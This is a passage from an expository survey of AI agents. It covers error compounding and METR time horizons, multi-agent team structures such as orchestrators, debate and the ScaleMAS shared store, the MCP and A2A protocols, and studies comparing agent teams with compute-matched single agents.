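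Lessons can also be stored in the model itself. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) did this with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that can be trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. The researchers trained 28 adapters on failures from the easiest level of GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, and then tested the agent on 86 harder tasks it hadn't seen. It solved 44 of them, compared with 35 without the adapters. Asawa and colleagues did not test such methods. One disadvantage is that a person can't read and correct an adapter, as they could a note in a file.

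### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes right with probability p regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance that all n steps go right is then pⁿ. For 100 steps, this is the 37% mentioned earlier when p is 0.99, and 90% when p is 0.999.

An agent with p = 0.99 has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has an even chance of completing 693. The second agent can handle tasks ten times as long, though a test of single steps would hardly show the difference. This is one reason a modest improvement in a model can make agents much more useful.

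Real agents do better than this formula suggests, because they can recover from mistakes. Suppose the agent catches and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any harm. The chance that a step causes lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r), so the chance of completing the task becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the result for 100 steps is again 90%, because catching nine out of ten mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. In the database run, the agent made one extra query and so avoided mistaking 4180 for a price in dollars.

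This calculation leaves out the work of repairing mistakes, and some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of the shop's customer records. Mistakes may also not be independent of one another. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models that did not reason before acting made more errors at later steps if their history contained errors. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3, was still relatively stable at turn 100.

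### Measuring how long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their "time horizon". An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it has to estimate the human time. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

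METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

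Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time-horizon measure and put the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought one of the main reasons was models' growing ability to adapt to mistakes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

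METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reports results for a new set of tasks, many of them longer or more open-ended than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

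The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old set had few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

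AI's time horizon can double at a steady rate without AI improving at a steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the later growth more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

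Anyone relying on an agent will care about success rates higher than 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out the large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The formula for compounding errors predicts that if an agent cannot recover from errors and has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons were about 20 and 55 minutes, which is close to that ratio.

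### Work that is harder to grade

METR's original tasks had clear instructions and results that a program could check, while real work is often messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

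The gap is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong. Naam's METR-based figures are extrapolations from a different benchmark index, and the companies' staff may give agents tasks that are vague or even impossible. METR warns that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole rather than relying on an automatic check. It also says that its horizons correspond to what a new employee or a freelancer could do, since the people it times don't know the project beforehand.

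The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

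The research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

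## How agents are connected into a team

Several agents can split a job that is too big for one context window, but each then knows only part of what the team has found. The connections between them determine which parts reach which agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues define a team by four things:

- A, its agents
- E, the environment they share, such as the web or a folder of code
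- C, the communication structure, which lists who can send messages to whom
- Ω, the orchestration policy, which covers how the team combines its agents' work and when it stops

Teams with the same agents and connections can still give different answers if they follow different policies. If seven out of ten agents answer "yes", majority voting returns "yes", while joining the answers together returns a long document in which three agents disagree. The policy also determines whether an orchestrator can overrule its subagents and whether the agents remember earlier rounds.

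### The main structures

A city's transport department might use ten agents to find out whether other cities have saved money by replacing diesel buses with electric ones. On the web, the agents might find two documents about the same city: a budget report showing that the fuel bill fell by half, and a maintenance contract showing that the new buses needed expensive batteries much sooner than planned. Anyone who read only one of these would get the wrong idea about the savings, so the team has to combine the information from both.

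In the simplest team, the agents don't communicate. All ten get the full question and send their answers to a program that merges them. If most of them find only the budget report, a majority vote will give the answer that the city saved money. Joining the answers together keeps the maintenance contract, but no agent has compared it with the budget. Kim and colleagues joined the answers in their experiments so that any benefit would come from trying several times and not from correcting errors. Independent agents also tend to repeat one another's searches, since none can see what the others have done.

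An orchestrator can prevent most of that repetition. It gives one subagent the fuel bills, another the maintenance costs, another the purchase prices, and so on, then reads the nine reports and writes the answer. It sees the two facts about the city together, provided that the subagents include both in their reports. But a subagent may read a hundred pages and return half a page. If the half page on maintenance leaves out which city signed the contract, the orchestrator can't connect the contract with the fuel bill, and it may not notice that anything is missing.

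In a debate, all ten agents first answer the question separately. Each then reads the other nine answers and revises its own, and they repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the procedure for language models in 2023. The agent that found the maintenance contract might be the only one to answer "no" in the first round, but in the second round the others read about the batteries and can change their answers. The agent that was right may instead switch to the wrong answer the other nine gave.

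A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets some subagents write to each other. The subagent working on fuel could ask the one working on maintenance whether the city had any unexpected costs, without waiting for the orchestrator to notice the connection. Both kinds of message use tokens, and the orchestrator may not be told everything its subagents have agreed on.

Many teams built in 2023 were pipelines, in which a programmer fixed the roles and their order in advance. MetaGPT imitated a software company. A product manager agent wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into a design, engineers wrote the code and a tester checked it. For the buses, a searcher might collect documents, an analyst compare the costs, a writer draft the answer and a reviewer check it. But if the searcher misses the maintenance contract, the later agents work without it.

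Newer pipelines often let an agent send work back to an earlier one. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each agent ends its turn by posting a summary to a group chat and choosing the next agent from at most three candidates. In the smallest version, a solver does the task, and a tester either returns it to the solver or passes it to a third agent, which writes the final summary. The tester decides how many times to return the work, so hard tasks go through more rounds than easy ones. The five-agent version adds an explorer, which examines the computer system before the solver starts, and an approver, which can send work back to the solver or the tester.

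The summaries leave out the tool results and the reasoning behind them, which keeps the chat short, but the approver has to look again to see the evidence. Sander and colleagues recommend adding roles only where tests show they help, because some simple coding agents have matched far more elaborate organisations.

### Messages and reading load

If every agent in a debate sends its answer to every other agent, a team of n agents exchanges n(n − 1) messages per round, or 90 for ten agents. An orchestrator with nine subagents is also a team of ten, but it sends nine assignments and receives nine reports, for a total of only 18 messages. With a hundred agents, the debate requires 9,900 messages per round and the orchestrated team requires 198.

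How agents are connected also determines how much each one has to read. At 500 tokens per message, each member of the ten-agent debate reads 4,500 tokens per round, which a modern model can easily handle. In a debate among a hundred agents, each reads 49,500 tokens per round, and its context window soon fills up. An orchestrator with 99 subagents has the same problem, since it must read 99 reports. But each subagent reads only one assignment, so the whole team reads about 99,000 tokens, compared with nearly five million in the debate.

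| Structure, with ten agents | Messages | What the agents read | Where findings can get lost | If an agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 10 answers, once | Only their own work | Two findings never meet before the merger | The team loses one answer |
| Orchestrator | 18 per round | The orchestrator reads nine reports, a subagent one assignment | In the subagents' reports | Losing the orchestrator stops the team |
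| Debate | 90 per round | Nine messages each | Among many repetitive answers | The rest can go on if they don't wait for it |
| Hybrid | 18 per round, plus direct messages | As with an orchestrator, plus direct messages | In exchanges the orchestrator never sees | Losing the orchestrator usually stops the team |
| Pipeline | 9 handovers | Often all the earlier summaries | At each handover | Work stops at that stage |

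Coordination takes time as well as tokens. Independent agents can all work at once, but an orchestrator may have to wait for its slowest subagent, and the last agent in a pipeline can't start until all the earlier ones have finished.

### Anthropic's research system

The research feature that Anthropic described in June 2025 is a good example of an orchestrator, because the company explained what went wrong as well as what worked. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a request goes through these steps:

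1. A lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan outside the context window, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each a part of the question.
3. The subagents search the web in parallel, judge what they find and report back.
4. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to create more subagents.
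5. When it has enough, a separate citation agent goes through the report and matches its claims to sources.

The lead agent's assignments mattered a great deal. At first, it could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The developers then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a report format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its part of the task.

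Early versions also matched effort poorly to the question, sometimes creating 50 subagents for a simple one, so the developers added rules of thumb to the instructions. Under these rules, finding a single fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may take 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may take more than 10 subagents.

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. One question asked for the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the team divided up the companies and found the answer.

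But the team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the division of labour helped. However, a single agent might not have used four times as many tokens well, since they would all have had to pass through one context window.

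The system also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90% by running several subagents at once and letting each make several tool calls at once. But the lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish. It couldn't redirect one that had gone off course, and the subagents couldn't tell each other what they had found. Anthropic thought at the time that most coding was a poor fit for such teams because it has fewer parts that agents can work on separately, but commercial coding products have since adopted subagents.

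### From blackboards to a searchable store

Agents can also work together without sending each other messages. In 1962, Allen Newell described a group of workers who all read from and write on a common surface. This idea became the basis for the blackboard systems of the 1970s and 1980s. One of the best known, Hearsay-II, was built to understand speech. Some of its programs dealt with sounds, others with words or grammar, and each wrote its guesses on the blackboard. A program became active when something it could use appeared there, so none of them had to call the others or contain any information about them.

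A shared medium suits a team whose members come and go. If an agent crashes, its finished work is still on the blackboard, and a new agent can catch up by reading it. Reading also took little computation for the old programs, but a language model has to process every token and may overlook the important ones. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* that this is the problem with having every language-model agent read the whole blackboard. A bigger team writes more, so each agent has more to read and can't easily tell which notes are good.

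Their own system, ScaleMAS, from October 2026, borrows its solution from the web. Nobody reads the whole web, because a search engine picks out a few pages and links lead to others. In ScaleMAS, all agents get the same instructions and none has a role. Each keeps the ordinary tools for its task and gets three more:

- Publish adds a message to the store. The message states what the agent did, what it found, how it got there and which earlier messages or documents it used.
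- Search takes a description in ordinary words and returns the best matches, eight at most.
- Visit opens particular messages by their address, again eight at most.

Every message appears with the messages it cites and up to eight later ones that cite it, so an agent can trace a claim back to its source or see how later messages used it. Nobody can edit or delete a message. The store also rejects any message that cites a nonexistent item or fails to explain what each cited item contributed.

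In the bus example, one agent might publish "I've compared the city's fuel bills before and after the change", with the figures and a link to the budget report. Another agent has found the maintenance contract. It searches the store for the city's name, finds the message about fuel, and publishes a comparison that cites it. Neither agent knows that the other exists, and the instructions describe the store to each agent as a record of its own earlier work.

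Search has to decide which eight messages to return. It combines how well a message matches the request with how much other messages have relied on it. Each message m has a citation weight sₘ, which starts at 0. When a new message cites it, the weight rises by a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1:

sₘ ← sₘ + α(1 − sₘ).

At every step of the run, all weights also shrink slightly, sₘ ← γsₘ. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.3 and γ to 0.98. The score of message m for a request q is then

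score(q, m) = sₘ + Rel(q, m) ÷ (the highest Rel of any message for q),

where Rel is a standard measure of how well the words match. A message with no matching words never appears, however often others have cited it.

Suppose an agent searches for "cost of replacing bus batteries". Message A matches best but has no citations, so its weight is 0 and its score is 0 + 1 = 1.00. Message B matches only 60% as well. With one citation, B's weight is 0.30 and its score is 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, so it ranks second. If another citation follows immediately, B's weight rises to 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.51 and its score to 1.11, which moves it ahead of A. If nobody cites B again, its weight drops to 0.39 after 13 more steps. Its score is then 0.99, and A ranks first again.

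The weight measures how much agents have used a message, so a wrong message can have a high weight. Agents never see the weights or who wrote each message, which may discourage them from following the majority, but they can raise the weight of their own messages by citing them. In one run, eight agents were trying to identify the author of a set of papers and had two candidates. One agent cited its own messages about the right candidate, and another agent cited one of them too, so these messages rose in the rankings. Four agents that had been pursuing the wrong candidate each switched after one search. In teams of two and four, every agent had given the wrong name. The formula would have raised messages about the wrong candidate in the same way if the agents had cited those first.

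Some evidence suggests that citations usually go to the right messages. In the tests with questions about web documents, Qi and colleagues knew which documents contained the evidence. Among messages that named a source, those naming one of these documents got about twice as many citations from other agents as the rest.

### How well ScaleMAS works

Qi and colleagues compared ScaleMAS with independent agents, debate, an orchestrator system called AOrchestra, and DeLM, a recent system with a blackboard that all agents read. Three of the four tasks were existing tests: answering hard questions from a collection of web documents, proving algebra theorems, and repairing real software.

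The fourth task, Contradiction Audit, was built for the study. It uses the documentation of 16 open-source projects, and another language model had written 20 contradictions into each project's documentation. In Docker's documentation, for example, one passage said that an installer had shrunk from 960 MB to 400 MB, and an altered passage said 720 MB. In one run, an agent noted the first figure at step 2. At step 218, a different agent read the altered passage, searched the store, found the note and reported the contradiction, which an agent working alone missed.

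On this task, a single agent running a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, found 4.1% of the contradictions, a team of sixteen found 29.4% and a team of 128 found 50.9%. Debate and DeLM never found more than 7%, while four independent agents found 8.1%. On the theorems, ScaleMAS improved from 24% with one agent to 56% with sixteen, then levelled off just below 60%. Debate did best with 32 agents and got worse with more, while DeLM did worse with 128 agents than with eight.

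On the web questions, debate, in which every agent reads everything, used 5.6 million tokens per question with two agents and 48.5 million with sixteen, but its accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. Eight ScaleMAS agents reached 60% with about 20 million tokens. ScaleMAS's advantage was much smaller with a stronger model, Claude 5 Sonnet. At about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents answered 79.8% correctly, eight debaters 73% and four independent agents 72%.

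Some of the benefit comes from good note-taking and not from teamwork. To separate the two, the researchers ran teams of four in which each agent could search only its own messages:

| Percentage correct, four agents | Shared store | Private stores | No store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 55.1 | 46.8 | 38.0 |
| Theorems | 42.0 | 38.0 | 36.0 |
| Software repair | 80.0 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| Contradictions | 10.0 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

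On the web questions, agents that could read only their own notes kept about half of the improvement over independent agents. Sharing accounted for the other half, and for about two thirds of the improvement on the theorems and software repair. The ranking also seems essential. Without the citation weight, the score of eight agents on the web questions fell from 60% to 40.8%, which is lower than the score of four agents with private stores. A shared store that returns the wrong messages may be worse than no sharing.

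The team also kept working when agents were absent. In one experiment, each agent had an 80% chance of missing each step. Eight ScaleMAS agents still proved 22% of the theorems, compared with 2% for a single agent that was absent as often. AOrchestra lost more than half of its score when agents missed only 20% of steps, because it depends on its orchestrator.

These scores make every kind of team look better than it is. On the three existing tests, a team succeeded if any of its agents submitted a correct answer, so a user would still have to work out which answer was correct. Contradiction Audit had no penalty for wrong reports. The comparisons between methods are fairer, because all of them were scored the same way. But Qi and colleagues designed Contradiction Audit to reward combining information from several agents, and they tested teams of more than sixteen agents only with the small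 model and on two tasks.

### Connecting agents from different developers

Each of these teams had a single developer who could make all its parts fit together. If the transport department wants its agents to search another city's budget database or get a quote from a bus manufacturer's agent, the two sides need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents.

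In MCP, the agent's side is called the host and the tool's side is a server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host a separate client, or connection, for each server. A search of the budget database would go like this:

1. The agent's model produces a tool call, such as a search for "battery replacement".
2. The host checks its security rules and passes the call to the client for that database.
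3. The client sends a request with the name of the tool, the search terms, the version of the protocol and a description of what the client can do.
4. The server runs the search and returns the result to the host.

The server receives only what it needs for its job. It can't read the whole conversation or see what other servers are doing. If it needs something from the user, such as permission to delete a record, it replies that it requires input. The client gets the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached.

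Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol required a client and a server to open a session, which the server had to remember. This was awkward for a popular service that runs on many machines, because each request had to reach a machine that knew about the session. The July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions, so any machine can answer any request. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, and the model includes it in its next call. The release broke some existing software. To make later changes less disruptive, the project now guarantees at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*).

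A2A has to work differently, because the manufacturer won't want to reveal its agent's tools, memory or plans. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) describes the agent card that the other side sees instead. The manufacturer publishes this file at a standard web address. It lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The department's agent reads the card and sends a message asking for the price of 40 electric buses, including replacement batteries.

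The manufacturer's agent can answer a simple question directly. For longer work, it creates a task, whose state the department's agent can follow. The task might go from "submitted" to "working", then to "input required" while the manufacturer's agent asks how far the buses have to travel each day, and back to "working" after the reply. When the task reaches "completed", the department's agent receives the quotation, which the protocol calls an artifact. The manufacturer's agent may have used MCP to look up its prices, but the department's agent never sees that.

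By default, the first call doesn't return until the task is finished or needs a reply. This works for a five-second job but not for one that takes twenty minutes. For long tasks, the department's agent can ask for an immediate response and check back from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the manufacturer an address to notify.

Companies already use A2A outside research and office work. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses it to connect Celia, its phone assistant, with agents inside individual apps. WeChat is adopting it so that such assistants can start messages and calls. Neither protocol can check whether an answer is right. A signed agent card can prove that the quotation came from the manufacturer, but the department still has to decide whether to believe the quotation's claims about the batteries.

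Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. The Agentic AI Foundation started in December 2025 with projects, including MCP, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A had been with the Linux Foundation since June 2025 and moved to the new foundation on 17 August 2026. By then the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

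Under MCP's governance rules, individual maintainers make the everyday technical decisions, not the foundation, and no company has a reserved seat. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision. Soria Parra is one of the protocol's inventors, and Delimarsky was working at Anthropic when the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced his promotion in April, so Anthropic, which created MCP, still has considerable influence through its staff. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and these changes need the support of two thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of the Linux Foundation's projects company.

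Agent2Agent (A2A) instead gave companies a formal role. Before A2A moved in August, its technical steering committee had eight seats, each belonging to a company, including Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce.

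## When adding agents helps and when it hurts

Protocols such as A2A make it easy to add agents to a team, but a bigger team also uses more computation, and that alone can improve the result. If ten agents using 50,000 tokens each answer the question about electric buses better than one agent using 50,000, the improvement may come from the teamwork or from the extra 450,000 tokens.

A compute-matched comparison separates the effect of adding agents from the effect of using more tokens by giving a single agent the same token budget as the team. The single agent can use those tokens to reason for longer, check its work, or answer the question ten times and return the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. Anthropic's 90.2% improvement did not come from such a comparison.

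### One agent with the team's budget

On problems that need only reasoning, most of the advantage of teams disappears when teams and single agents have equal token budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested models from three families on questions that link several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. With the same number of thinking tokens, single agents did as well as teams or better. *PACE* (2026) pooled 96 comparisons from several studies in which thinking tokens were matched. Two kinds of team scored on average only 0.7 percentage points below single agents, and the teams were ahead in a third of the comparisons.

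The result also depends on how well the single agent uses its computation. In one set of comparisons in *PACE*, teams were ahead 42% of the time against a model that reasoned once and answered, but only 25% of the time against a stronger single-agent baseline. That baseline had an unfair advantage because it took the best of several entries. In one exception, multi-agent debate beat single-agent self-consistency by 1.3 points on one test with comparable computation.

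Information theory offers a reason to expect little from teams here. Let Y be the right answer, X the evidence, and M the message in which one agent summarises X for another. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is the amount of information that one thing contains about another. A half-page report on bus maintenance can't contain more information about the savings than the hundred pages behind it. An agent that read everything and used it perfectly would therefore never need a team. But real models overlook material in long texts, so an orchestrator may do better with a good half page than with the hundred pages.

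It is also fair to compare a team with a single agent on how long they take, not only on how well they do with equal tokens. A team that works in parallel may finish much sooner, and someone with a deadline may be willing to pay four times as much for that.

### Five structures on six kinds of work

Answering a question is different from working through a long task with tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al.) compared five structures: a single agent, independent agents, an orchestrator with subagents, debate, and a hybrid. Most teams had three working agents. The study covered 260 configurations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests. Within each test, all configurations had the same prompts and tools.

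| Test | Success of one agent | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

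The changes are relative, so +80.8% means that success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Debate did best on the web questions (+9.2%) and the office tasks (+5.6%). The average change over all six tests and every kind of team was −0.3%.

Records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. For a question about a merger, one subagent could follow the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations, and none needed the others' results to start. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The team's messages used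 up tokens it needed for planning.

The drop of 70% is not evidence against voting, because the program that joined the independent agents' answers took no vote.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the match seems to have been loose. They allowed a single agent 10 iterations of its loop and an orchestrated team up to 45. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as orchestrated teams, with almost the same success rate, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens in total. If so, the teams' losses are worse than they look, and extra computation may explain part of their gain on financial analysis. The budget was also tiny, since 4,800 tokens divided among three agents leave each with little room to reason. Eight ScaleMAS agents used about 20 million tokens on one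 web question.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The study reports error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for orchestrated teams. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents failed 53.4% of the time.

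The difference is far smaller when measured by finished tasks. Independent agents failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and orchestrated teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. It still makes sense that orchestrated teams did better than independent agents, because an orchestrator can reject a bad report before it reaches the final answer, while a program that only joins the independent agents' answers together will include the bad ones.

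### The 45% threshold and the R² of 0.373

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation with 20 parameters that predicts the success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. They conclude that adding agents brings diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

The equation accounted for roughly 37% of the variation in success rates on configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, had an R² of 0.360. The other 16 parameters, which include all the measures of coordination, added almost nothing to the prediction.

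The full equation picked the best structure for 87% of the held-out configurations. But these came from the same six tests, so the equation already reflected how other models had done on each test. For each of three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be the best structure for web questions. An R² of this size supports the claim that the patterns exist in these six tests, but it doesn't allow a developer to calculate what a fourth agent would add to a new job.

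The evidence for the threshold is weaker than it sounds. The threshold is a ratio of two coefficients, and the numerator, the direct effect of the number of agents, is not clearly different from zero. The coefficient for falling returns is also uncertain. The 260 configurations come from only six tests, and allowing for that, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance is 10.5%, compared with 0.4% if the configurations are treated as independent. The researchers call saturation their most robust finding, but the result that survives their stricter check is that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

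Some saturation is still very likely, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can improve by only ten points. But a 45% cut-off doesn't separate a task's difficulty from its structure. Teams did badly on the Minecraft tasks, which were above the cut-off but were also the most sequential. Orchestrated teams also did worse on the command-line tasks, which were below the cut-off, while debate improved results on the office tasks, which were above it at 62.9%.

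All the models date from about 2025. With the three newer ones, the best team still beat the single agent on web questions, by 3 points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 points for each of the two Gemini 3.0 models.

### How many agents

Kim and colleagues mostly used small teams, but a few runs had up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and debate among copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro worked best with fewer.

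In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents from one to eight. The agents shared one model and took turns in a group discussion for three rounds. Small models with seven or eight billion parameters generally did worse in groups than alone. Larger models tended to improve as agents were added, then decline. Longer discussions might have caused the decline by filling the context window, so the researchers padded every discussion to the same length with neutral text, but performance still rose and then fell. In abstract algebra, accuracy was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

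The experiment is good evidence that more discussion can hurt, but weak evidence for a peak at four or at any other particular number. Each subject had only 17 questions, and the researchers ran each setting three times, so the three percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, were also old by 2026.

Another study of group size seems to favour about eight agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) had between one and 32 agents write web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book about why adding programmers to a software project can slow it down. The number of tokens per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents, then rose.

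But tokens per agent is an odd thing to minimise. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest, and this part of the study did not measure whether bigger teams wrote better software. We can conclude at most that each agent had the least to read and write in a team of eight.

### Twenty-three hard problems

In December 2026, *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reported much stronger results for teams. The experiment tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. The paper also proposes a field of "agent management science", which would study how to organise and oversee agents and take its first hypotheses from research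 on human organisations.

In ordinary collaboration, agents that read one another's work soon settle on the same approach, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin", and keep refining it even if it leads nowhere. To counter this, their system works in phases, first making agents look for different approaches and then having a team check each promising answer. The same idea appears in research on groupthink in committees.

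This is consistent with the saturation finding. The independent agents solved well under 45% of the problems, so a team could still improve on them under Kim and colleagues' rule, though the comparison is rough because the rule refers to one agent working alone. The type of task probably matters more. A hard proof may have many possible starting points, and checking a finished argument is usually easier than finding one, so agents can try several approaches at once and discard the failures. In Minecraft there was usually one sensible next step, so extra agents had nothing to explore.

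The results count against the idea that a team helps only on tasks with separate parts, such as the merger question. A proof can be hard to divide and still benefit from several attempts, if the attempts really differ. Two ways of organising agents with the same model scored 21 points apart, which suggests that "a team" is too broad a category to test. In another experiment, on a task called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, and which one was better depended on the task.

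Each improvement in the mathematics result was only five problems, from 8 to 13 to 18 out of 23. We also can't tell from the success rates alone how much of the gain came from the organisation and how much from any extra computation it used. Running several phases and a checking team can take a lot of computation.

### Correcting errors by voting

When no agent can recognise a right answer more reliably than it can produce one, checking is difficult, but voting may still work. Suppose agents answer a question independently, each with probability p of being right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong agents give the same answer. They keep voting until one answer leads by k votes.

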